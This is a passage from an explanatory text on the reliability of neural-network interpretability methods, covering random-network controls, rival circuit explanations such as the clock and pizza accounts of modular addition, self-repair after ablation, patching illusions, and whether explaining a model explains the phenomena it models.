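The control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still turns each word into a fairly consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is accurately described as "the word Tuesday". Heap and colleagues found that features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores did not reflect this difference. The comparison with the salmon is slightly unfair, because the description of the "Tuesday" feature is true of the random network. It would still be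 a mistake to treat a high score as evidence that training had produced something.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They took activations from trained language models and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, so that it could not freely learn its features. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. In a test of editing the model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for ordinary ones. In one version, however, each feature's direction could turn by up to 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves a lot of room for learning in a space with thousands of dimensions.

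Korznikov and colleagues ran a test whose results are harder to dismiss because the true features were known. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 features, some common and most rare. All four types of autoencoder they tried reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

### Explanations as estimates

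*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, as pollsters treat a figure for voting intentions. An estimate needs a margin of error and a comparison with what chance would produce. Researchers should also state in advance which questions the explanation has to answer (such as what happens if a certain head is ablated), what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. The overall error of an explanation e is then

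L(e) = average over the questions of D(network's answer, e's answer)

where D measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest L. If several tie, researchers should report all of them.

To check that a result reflects what the network has learned, researchers repeat the whole analysis on random networks with the same architecture and calculate

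p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tried)

If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, a language model from 2018. Probes for whether a film review was positive easily beat guesswork at every layer, but the test could not distinguish BERT from its random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is available from the words themselves and random layers pass it on.

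Probes for the latitude and longitude of places show the distinction more clearly. In a small Pythia model, the word vectors before the first layer already accounted for about 45% of the variation in these coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something to what the word vectors supplied.

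The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. An explanation can pass this test even when other explanations fit the trained network equally well. The paper's example is a network even simpler than the one for XOR, in which two neurons each copy the input and the output is "yes" if either neuron is active. Either neuron alone is a perfect circuit of the smallest possible size. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help choose between them, because swapping the two neurons changes nothing.

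Further interventions can decide between the competing explanations. If a researcher switches on one of the neurons when the input is 0, the output changes to "yes", but a circuit that contains only the other neuron predicts "no". Switching on the other neuron instead rules out the other one-neuron circuit, leaving only the explanation that includes both neurons. In the four-neuron XOR network, setting n1 to 1 when both inputs are 0 also produces a "yes" that the circuit of n3 and n4 doesn't predict. Some of the competing explanations in small networks therefore remain only because too few interventions have been tested. In a large network, nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates, since a backup may become active only in certain contexts.

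### Clocks and pizzas

The rival explanations so far have been of a single network. Two networks can also solve the same task in different ways, but this does not make the explanation of either one ambiguous. The best-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that added numbers modulo 113, so that sums wrapped around to 0 after 112. The network represented each number as an angle and added the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is 270 degrees and 5 is 150. The sum is 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60 degrees, or 2.

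Networks work with coordinates rather than angles, so the transformer used the cosine and sine of each angle and combined them by multiplication:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 9 and 5 this gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60 degrees. A matching formula gives the sine. The network then scored every possible answer by how close its angle was to the angle of the sum. It did this on several circles at once, with the numbers wrapping around each at a different speed, which made the right answer stand out more from its neighbours.

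Later that year, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described networks that instead averaged the two points on the circle. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), at an angle of 210 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 420 degrees, which is the position of the answer, 2. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, the midpoint is in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, so the network only has to recognise the line.

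The strength of a pizza network's signal depends on the difference between the two numbers, while a clock network's doesn't. The midpoint of 9 and 5 is half as far from the centre of the circle as that of 1 and 1, and the midpoint of numbers on opposite sides, such as 8 and 2, is at the centre and indicates no direction. Zhong and colleagues used this dependence to tell the networks apart. Networks with ordinary attention tended towards the clock, and networks forced to attend equally to both numbers tended towards the pizza. Some networks ran several procedures in parallel, and a complete explanation of such a network has to include all of them.

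*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that what earlier researchers took for different algorithms are versions of one, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. According to the exact theorem, a whole number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. If the remainders are 2 and 1, for example, the number must be 5. In the networks, each circle similarly narrows down the answer, and the circles together determine it.

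The clock and the pizza may still be correct descriptions, because multiplying coordinates and averaging points are different operations, with different effects when the two numbers are far apart. The unifying account describes what the networks have in common, ignoring how each circle combines the two numbers.

Real conflicts about a single network also occur. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a case involving a group operation other than modular addition. Two teams published explanations of the same model that seemed valid but proposed incompatible mechanisms. The explanations conflicted because each was incomplete. The researchers who pointed out the conflict found structure that both teams had missed and gave a more complete account that reconciled the two.

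### The argument that a network explains itself

What a network does doesn't depend on how many explanations people can give for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network has only one ur-explanation, the ideal explanation that they think its computations contain.

They apply their "no miracles" argument to networks as well as to researchers' explanations, reasoning that a network's success on new data would be a miracle if its internal structure did not correspond to structure in the world. They then claim in a single sentence, without a separate argument, that the ur-explanation is unique. The "no miracles" argument can't establish this, because it shows why a successful explanation is likely to be true, but not how many different explanations could be equally successful.

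The complete record of a network's arithmetic for a given input is unique, but people need a shorter account, and there may be several ways to shorten the record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the network at every layer, reduces the number. In the four-neuron network, an account that mentions only n3 and n4 fails because it doesn't include the values of n1 and n2. "n3 computes OR" also fails, because it doesn't predict that n3 will be 1 for one active input and 2 for two. "n3 counts the active inputs" passes. This standard would eliminate many of the explanations that Méloux and colleagues counted. They suggest a similar requirement, that an explanation account for all of a network's states and justify leaving out any component.

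Explanations of language models, such as the Mary and John circuit, fall far short of such a standard, and once researchers accept an approximate match, several explanations may match equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that a network may implement one particular algorithm, but points out that researchers can't identify it without evidence that rules out the other candidates.

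When the evidence does not decide between explanations, scientists often prefer the one with the most virtues, such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list several virtues and distinguish three kinds of simplicity, which can rank the same explanations differently: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough, and ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation. Fruitfulness, another virtue on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list, is more useful here. A fruitful explanation also fits data that was not available when it was proposed, so fruitfulness can decide between rivals that predict different results in new cases. The clock and pizza explanations make different predictions for numbers on opposite sides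 of a circle.

### Descriptions at different levels

A biologist can explain an animal's movement by its muscles, and a muscle's contraction by the proteins in its cells. Neither explanation makes the other redundant. Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers should likewise expect explanations of a network at more than one level, and they criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition" into parts. A single step in a mechanism at one level, such as a neuron firing, has its own mechanism at the level below.

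On this view, some apparent failures are harmless. Williams and colleagues think that when a larger sparse autoencoder splits up the features of a smaller one, both sets may be useful for different purposes, just as a doctor and a chemist describe the same blood differently. Researchers tend to treat this splitting as a sign that they have not yet found the real features, but Williams and colleagues recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

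The pluralist reply works well for modular addition. The same network can be described both as combining evidence from several circles and as adding angles on each circle, because the second description fills in a step that the first leaves open. The reply also accounts for the two readings of n3, since "at least one input is active" and "both inputs are active" are coarser versions of the same count.

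Some explanations conflict even when they have the same aim and level of detail. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations that differ in either respect can coexist, so they kept both fixed and looked for explanations that still conflicted. If two circuits at the same level imply different answers about whether changing a certain neuron would change the output, at most one of them is right. A network also can't both add the angles on a given circle and merely average the points, even if some people have reason to ask about the circle and others to ignore it.

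## What an intervention shows about a component's role

In the earlier network, neurons A and B each copy the input x, and the output is 1 if either is active. The network fails if both neurons are deleted, but deleting A alone or B alone doesn't change the output. Someone who tried only the two single deletions might conclude that neither neuron does anything.

In a second network, B computes ReLU(x − A) instead, so it gives 0 while A works and copies x if A is missing. Deleting A again leaves the output unchanged, but here A alone produced the original output and B was only a backup. Philosophers call the first arrangement overdetermination and the second preemption. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) explains that an experimenter can expose preemption by holding part of the system at the value it actually had. Deleting A while holding B at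 its normal value leaves the first network's output at 1 but changes the second's to 0.

Standard circuit searches tend to miss arrangements in which either of two connections is sufficient, because a small circuit can be faithful with only one of them, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out.

### Self-repair in language models

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. The model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). The researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its output raises the score of the model's top answer while every other layer keeps its normal output. Its total effect is how far that score falls when researchers replace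 the layer's output with its output from another prompt and let the later layers respond.

Removing a layer should lower the top answer's score by at least the layer's direct effect, since later layers may also depend on it. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than usual. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less once a layer that had been raising it was missing. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla was trained without it.

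The two responses imply different things about what the ablated layer did. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes a case in which one component raises the right answer's score and a later one cancels 70% of the increase. If the first adds 1, the second subtracts 0.7, and together they add 0.3. Without the first component, the second has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the first one's job.

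Rushing and Nanda studied single heads instead of whole layers, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that Rushing and Nanda doubted that any single explanation would account for it. Removing a helpful head sometimes raised the score. Some of the repair came from the way a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size before calculating its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. This effect accounted for up to about 30% of the repair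 on average.

Later work suggests that self-repair is more regular than it looked. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four language models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the signal for the answer. The researchers weakened this signal in steps instead of deleting it, and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the answer. They compared the results with a straight line:

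contribution = b + γλ

where b and γ are constants for each component, and λ is the strength of the signal: 1 is normal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A backup that switched on only after a failure would stay level until the signal fell below some threshold and then rise. Instead, the contributions followed lines closely enough that fits at three strengths predicted the values in between. Of the 81 components, 68 clearly responded to the signal, and 52 of those contributed more as it weakened. Seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test in the Mary and John circuit also did so. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent repair comes from counterweights that already operate in the intact model.

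Some of GPT-2's heads compensate for ablated heads by doing more than ceasing to suppress the answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three name movers and the eight backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. They then ranked the other heads by how much more each one mattered once the name movers were missing. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. A head that only cancelled the name movers' output would have mattered less once they were missing. Both studies' results fit a head that contributes almost nothing in a normal run and steadily more as the name movers' signal weakens.

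Correction may also be part of a model's normal processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The next layer scales its correction to the size of the previous layer's contribution, so ablating one layer probably leaves the next with less to correct. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so the pattern can't explain its backup name movers.

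Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers removed the circuit for the concept of animacy from four models, then repeated the search they had used to find it and found almost nothing to replace it. The search could have missed a more widely distributed backup.

McGrath and colleagues ask whether the components responsible for an output are those that produce it in the intact network or those that compensate after an ablation. In the second toy network, B gives 0 whenever A works, which suggests that A is responsible for the normal output, while B helps explain what the network would do without A.

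### The patching illusion

An intervention can also give credit to a part that does no work. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with another network that copies its input. It has three neurons:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

output = 0 × h1 + 2 × h2 + 1 × h3

Only h3 contributes to the output. h1 carries the input, but its weight in the output is 0. h2 would affect the output if it ever changed, but it is always 0. Patching h1 or h2 alone from one input to another therefore does not change the output.

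Patching the diagonal direction that combines h1 and h2 equally does have an effect. Suppose a researcher patches this direction from a run on the input 5 into a run on the input 1:

1. The normal states of the three neurons are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1).
2. The position along the diagonal depends only on the sum of h1 and h2, which is 5 in the first run and 1 in the second.
3. The patch has to raise the sum by 4 while moving along the diagonal, so it adds 2 to each neuron.
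4. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

Patching h3 would give exactly the same output, but here h3 has not changed. The patch uses h1 to pick up the difference between the inputs and h2 to affect the output. The network never uses this pathway on its own.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads send the position of the repeated name to the name movers. A feed-forward layer between the two groups of heads contributes little to the task, according to Wang and colleagues. Distributed alignment search nevertheless found a direction in this layer that seemed to carry the position. Patching the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas patching the whole layer increased the preference by 8%.

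The researchers then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, which corresponds to h1. This part can't affect the output by itself, so removing it should make little difference if the direction really carried the signal. Instead, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed a similar test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. A value above 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The illusion may also explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that does not seem to store it, such as making a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

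Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as ordinary facts about distributed representations. They argue that h3 would also fail the test. The output stays the same if h2 falls by 1 and h3 rises by 2, so part of the h3 direction also has no effect on the output. When they removed that part and patched from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

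This figure depends on the direction's length. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues did not restore its length. Rescaling it to length 1 gives the full 5, but the misleading diagonal also gives 5 after the same treatment, because both directions reduce to the same line. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network, which supports a milder version of the objection. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, since rotating the axes can make the diagonal take the place of h3. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

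Wu and colleagues also regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. A drop in the right name's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%, for example, would remove about half of the model's preference for that name without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the effect is still large for a single component, because several components in a circuit often send the same signal, and three with this effect would reverse the answer.

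Comparing a direction with the whole state that contains it gives a simpler warning sign. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that if researchers divide a state into perpendicular parts, then to a first approximation

effect of the whole ≈ effect of one part + effect of the rest

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the GPT-2 case, the rest of the layer would have to contribute about −55%, since 46.7 − 55 is about −8. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that distributed alignment search, trained in the usual way, picked out parts with larger effects than the whole state at most of the places they tested inside language models. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, training the search to match the whole state's effect. A large effect may therefore reflect how researchers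 trained the search more than what the network does.

### States the network never enters by itself

An intervention can put a network in a state that no input produces. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, (3, 2, 1) is such a state, because every input gives h2 = 0 and h1 = h3. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations may also create such states. The network was not trained on them, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

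*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, and it distinguishes harmless cases from pernicious ones. The toy network has an example of each. Patching h3 from 5 into 1 gives the state (1, 0, 5), which is as impossible as (3, 2, 1). This is harmless because the output doesn't depend on h1 and depends on h3 as it normally does. The diagonal patch is pernicious because it produces the same output through h2.

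In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that the distance between a patched state and natural ones is not enough to identify these interventions, because it can be large whether or not the reason is right. To reduce the risk of being misled, Rushing and Nanda recommend either holding the final rescaling fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

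Some compensation also occurs without deletion. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found it in a small language model after researchers stored each weight in certain heads with 4 bits. The heads still worked, but less accurately.

Neuroscientists face the same problem. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which temporarily silencing a brain region immediately disrupted zebra finches' singing, but destroying the region caused problems that later disappeared. The birds could therefore learn or relearn to sing without it. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate effect to disruption of downstream circuits. Ablation in a neural network resembles temporary silencing, because the remaining weights do not adjust. To imitate permanent destruction, researchers would have to remove the component and continue training.

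### From causal relevance to causal role

Even an intervention with a clear effect may not reveal a component's role. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods of brain research to a simulation of a chip used in early video game consoles. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still run each of three games. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, such as Donkey Kong. Each of these transistors is a simple switch that helps with basic operations, and the other games happened not to need it, so the result doesn't show that it specialises in Donkey Kong.

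Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To get from one to the other, they propose principles that amount to six questions:

- How much does the result depend on the way researchers measured it?
- Is this component the right thing to study, or would a smaller or larger unit explain the behaviour better?
- Does the network use the information that the component carries?
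- What operation does the component perform?
- How do the components depend on one another?
- What stays the same across inputs, training runs and models?

The first question applies to all the others. Researchers can address the rest in any order, and the answer to the last may lead them to reconsider what to study.

The strongest of GPT-2's name movers is head 9 in layer 9 (counting from 0). Zhang and Nanda showed that an experiment can detect or miss the name movers depending on how researchers corrupt the prompt.

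A single head may also be too small a unit. Wu and colleagues searched the outputs of layer 9's heads for the name that the model should give. Leaving out head 9 hurt the search most, but they could not change the model's answer using head 9 alone. They needed up to 11 of the layer's 12 heads to do about as well as with all 12.

The evidence that the network uses the position information is stronger. Makelov and colleagues identified the direction in the residual stream that most affects whether the name movers attend to "Mary" or "John". Patching this direction was enough to reverse the model's preference on average. The experiment tested the three name movers together, so it does not isolate head 9's contribution.

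Wang and colleagues claim that the head copies whichever name it attends to. It might instead raise the scores of all names. If the head copies, replacing "Mary" with "Anne" at the position it reads should raise the score of "Anne" in particular. Wang and colleagues' test of the head's weights supports the copying account.

Hu and colleagues give an example of dependence between components in mice. While a mouse prepares to move, a region on each side of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the end of the waiting period. This suggests that either side can maintain the plan and help to restore the other. In a comparable experiment on GPT-2, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers while fixing the outputs of the heads that their method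 had identified as backups at their normal values. The preference for "Mary" then fell sharply, so the backup heads were responsible for much of the repair.

The label "backup" does not hold for all inputs. Rushing and Nanda report that on ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation, so "copies names" describes these heads better than "backup". That description may not apply to every model, since in GPT-2 medium some of the heads that directly affect the output attend to neither name.

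### Whether flexible computation rules out mechanisms

Self-repair can also be used to argue against causal-mechanistic explanation itself. Researchers find mechanisms by changing parts and observing what happens. According to this argument, if a network can produce the same behaviour with different parts, the behaviour does not belong to any particular set of them, and knowing the parts would be of limited use for predicting or controlling the network. Philosophers call it "multiple realisability" when different underlying processes can produce the same higher-level state or behaviour.

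The premise is partly true, but the conclusion does not follow. In any single run, the input and the weights determine every activation, so the network uses one definite set of steps even if others were available. The alternatives also seem limited. Chinchilla's middle layers restored only about 70% of the loss, and the search for another animacy circuit found almost nothing.

Self-repair can itself have a mechanistic explanation. Ahmad and colleagues could predict how later components would respond as a signal weakened. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model's layers may gradually improve a prediction of the next token. An early component might mark that a task needs doing, and the first suitable head to receive the mark would do the task and signal that it is done. If that head were missing, the mark would remain and a later head could respond to it. This is still speculative, and Rushing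 and Nanda note that induction heads do not seem to have such replacements.

Redundancy is also common in biology. A person can live with one kidney, but physiologists can still explain how each kidney filters blood. Neuroscientists concluded from the experiments on mice that the mechanism of motor planning includes two coupled and partly redundant regions, not that motor planning has no mechanism.

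An account of the intact network may not predict what happens after an intervention. Someone who knew only about the name movers would expect GPT-2 to fail without them. Engineers who want to remove a behaviour from a model also need to know what could replace the parts they delete. Finding these replacements is harder than tracing the normal pathway, because a replacement may do nothing until several other parts have failed, and the number of combinations to test grows exponentially with the number of parts. Biology shows that redundant systems have mechanisms, but researchers may not be able to find all the replacements in a large language model.

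## Whether explaining the model explains the world: the arguments

Suppose a network learns to predict the tide at one harbour from years of gauge readings. Researchers trace its circuit exactly and find that it adds two regular cycles to an average level. With invented heights in metres, and t as the time in hours, it computes

height = 5 + 2 cos(2πt / 12.42) + 0.7 cos(2πt / 12)

The cycles drift in and out of step. When they line up, high water is 2.7 metres above average. About a week later, when they oppose each other, it is 1.3 metres above average. The circuit completely explains why the network predicts a very high tide on one day and a modest one on another.

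The circuit does not explain the tides, because nothing in it corresponds to the Moon's gravity, their main cause. Someone who knew only the circuit could not work out how the tides would change if the Moon were twice as heavy. An astronomer might notice that 12.42 hours is half the time the Moon takes to return to the same part of the sky, and suspect a connection, but the knowledge of the Moon's motion comes from outside the network.

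Researchers disagree about how typical this case is. Some expect a network that predicts well to have learned something about the processes behind its data. Others think it usually learns only the patterns those processes leave in the data.

### Two kinds of ignorance about a network

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. People may not know how it learns and computes, or what it has learned from its data.

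Researchers can remove one kind of ignorance without the other. In one of Boge's examples, physicists found out what neural networks relied on without examining their weights. They trained the networks to recognise simulated collisions that involved a hypothetical new particle, then removed information about chosen physical quantities from the data and measured how much worse the networks did. In one version of the simulation, removing information about the particle's mass was enough to reduce a network to guessing. In another, the physicists also had to remove information about the directions in which the collision's products flew off.

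The physicists had written the simulation, so they knew which quantities to try. Boge worries more about real discoveries, where nobody knows which quantities to try. For instance, a network that groups data without labels might pick out a class of events that no theory predicts, and physicists might not have the concepts to say what the events have in common.

Boge also argues that a network's weights generally have no meaning of their own, and that what the network as a whole represents depends entirely on what people take its inputs and outputs to be. The four-neuron XOR network could be about two light switches or the truth of two statements, with the same weights.

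Finding a circuit can reduce both kinds of ignorance. The tide circuit shows how the network computes a height and that the network has learned a 12.42-hour cycle. But researchers would still not know why the sea has this cycle.

### Evidence for the link

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) rejects the natural assumption, set out in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, that scientists have to understand a model before it can help them understand anything else. Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to such understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model with its target system.

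The argument starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard to represent people of two races. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated, even though every coin would have stayed put with up to 70% of its neighbours different. The model shows how mild preferences could produce segregation without any institutional racism. It does not show that any actual city became segregated in this way, which would require evidence about why people move. Some limited evidence of this kind appeared about twenty years later.

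The details of the implementation make no difference to this explanation. Schelling's rule gives the same result with coins or with software, and nobody needs to know which coin moved when. Sullivan argues that people can similarly do without many details of a neural network, and compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- **Skin cancer.** A network classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates whether it is cancerous, so the link is strong.
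- **Hospital records.** A network called Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 conditions. It did unexpectedly badly on diabetes without complications, perhaps because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which makes the tests poor at distinguishing patients. The network may therefore partly track doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the development of disease.
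- **Faces.** A network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the cues it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose for such photographs. Here the link is very weak.

All three cases are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that the link accounts for the difference between them. Until there is evidence for the link, a network can show only how something might be possible, for example that medical records contain enough information to predict schizophrenia.

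Sullivan allows that the inside of a network can matter. People who know only a network's inputs and outputs can learn little from it, and they need some way to check whether it relies on a proxy, such as the snow behind the wolves in a set of photographs. A circuit could provide that check. If researchers found that Deep Patient's prediction of diabetes depended on whether a doctor had ordered a test, they would have good reason not to read the prediction as an account of the disease, though the circuit could not replace medical evidence.

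The skin cancer case supports less than it seems to. Evidence about moles makes it reasonable to trust the classification and helps a doctor explain why a patient needs a biopsy, but it does not explain how a skin cell becomes cancerous. The link is strong because a mole's appearance is a reliable sign of cancer, which it can be without causing it.

### Patterns and the causes behind them

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan overstates how much networks explain and misidentifies the main obstacle. According to Jensen, networks have a firm basis in data, but scientists don't know the causal mechanisms behind the dependencies that networks find. Jensen calls this lack of knowledge mechanism uncertainty.

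On this account, networks resemble what philosophers call phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without explaining it. A standard example is the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

1/λ = R(1/n² − 1/m²)

where λ is the wavelength, R is a constant, and n and m are whole numbers with m larger than n. Setting n to 2 and m to 3 gives 656 nanometres, the wavelength of a red line in hydrogen's spectrum. The formula was accurate decades before Niels Bohr's model of the atom offered an explanation in terms of electrons moving between energy levels.

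The tide network fits this description well. Its cycles describe the water in the harbour but leave out what moves it. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, also compare networks with phenomenological models, and argue that people build networks with little regard to the theories of the field where they will use them. Schelling's model started from a proposed cause, so social scientists knew what to look for, whereas the tide circuit includes no proposed cause that anyone could confirm.

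Part of the disagreement is over words. Sullivan's link already includes evidence that the causes or dependencies in a model also operate in its target, so evidence about causes would reduce both kinds of uncertainty. The two kinds differ when the pattern itself is in doubt. With Deep Patient, researchers first need to know whether the pattern concerns patients' health or doctors' habits. Researchers already know what the tidal pattern concerns and lack only its cause.

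More data of the same kind may not reveal the cause. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that many incompatible mechanisms can produce practically the same relationships within the range the data cover. If so, neither accurate prediction nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that a proposed mechanism is the right one.

School grades make the problem concrete. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, fitted a simple model to records from Portuguese schools, which grade pupils from 0 to 20:

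maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

A pupil who is two points ahead of another in Portuguese should therefore be about 1.5 points ahead in maths. If skill in language helps pupils with maths, tutoring that raised a pupil's Portuguese grade by two points might raise the maths grade by about 1.5. But if both grades depend on how much pupils study at home, the same tutoring might not affect maths. The existing grades fit both explanations, so distinguishing them would require evidence about causes, such as the effect of tutoring.

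This is a different problem from several circuits fitting one network. Even if researchers proved that only one circuit fit a network, its training data could still have come from either of two mechanisms in the world.

### Whether parts of a network stand for parts of the world

In the simple model of grades, every number has a meaning. The 10.46 is the expected maths grade of a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese, and the 0.77 is the strength of the association between the two grades. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model elementwise representational if all its variables, relations and parameters stand for something in the phenomenon. Scientists can learn about the phenomenon by inspecting such a model piece by piece.

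They also trained a three-layer neural network on all the information in the records. Its average squared error on new pupils was 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the simple model, but its weights no longer stood for anything about pupils. A large weight might raise, lower or barely affect the predicted grade, depending on all the other weights.

Freiesleben and colleagues reject the reply that a network's parts do have counterparts in the world, which researchers would find if they looked hard enough. Training does not require such counterparts, and some techniques discourage them. Dropout, for example, keeps the network from relying on any one part. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and altering a neuron that seems to stand for a concept often fails to change the prediction in the way the concept would suggest. They conclude that analysing single elements will be "a hopeless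 enterprise" for scientists who want to learn about the phenomenon the network models.

Their alternative is to treat the network as representing the phenomenon only as a whole. If training penalises squared errors, the best possible network m gives the average outcome for each set of inputs:

m(x) = average maths grade of pupils with characteristics x

Researchers can then use the whole function to estimate, for example, how maths grades vary with Portuguese grades. They average the network's predictions over pupils with the same Portuguese grade, leaving the pupils' other characteristics as they are, and estimate how far off the result might be. The two grades were clearly related for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range, the data contained too few pupils for a reliable answer.

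This procedure makes no use of circuits. It would give the same answer about pupils for two networks with the same outputs, even if they computed those outputs differently, as the clock and pizza networks do when they add numbers. If the aim is to learn about the phenomenon, a difference between circuits that affects no output is therefore not evidence of a difference in the world.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish this aim from auditing a model. An auditor may want to know how a network responds to combinations of inputs that never occur, or what one of its neurons does. Ablation and patching suit auditing, since they often put a network into states that no real input produces. A scientist who wants to learn about pupils must use realistic inputs. Even then, an ordinary predictive network represents only associations. To draw conclusions about causes, the scientist needs experimental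 data or further assumptions about the causal structure.

Their objection to interpreting circuits as representing parts of the world is strong, but it does not rule out every such interpretation. Researchers now disagree about how common neurons with several unrelated meanings are, so this part of the objection is weaker than it was in 2022. Also, a network is not elementwise representational if some of its elements represent nothing, but its other elements may still represent something. The 12.42-hour cycle in the tide network does correspond to the Moon's apparent motion, although nobody could establish this by studying the network alone.

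### Whether training takes in the world's structure

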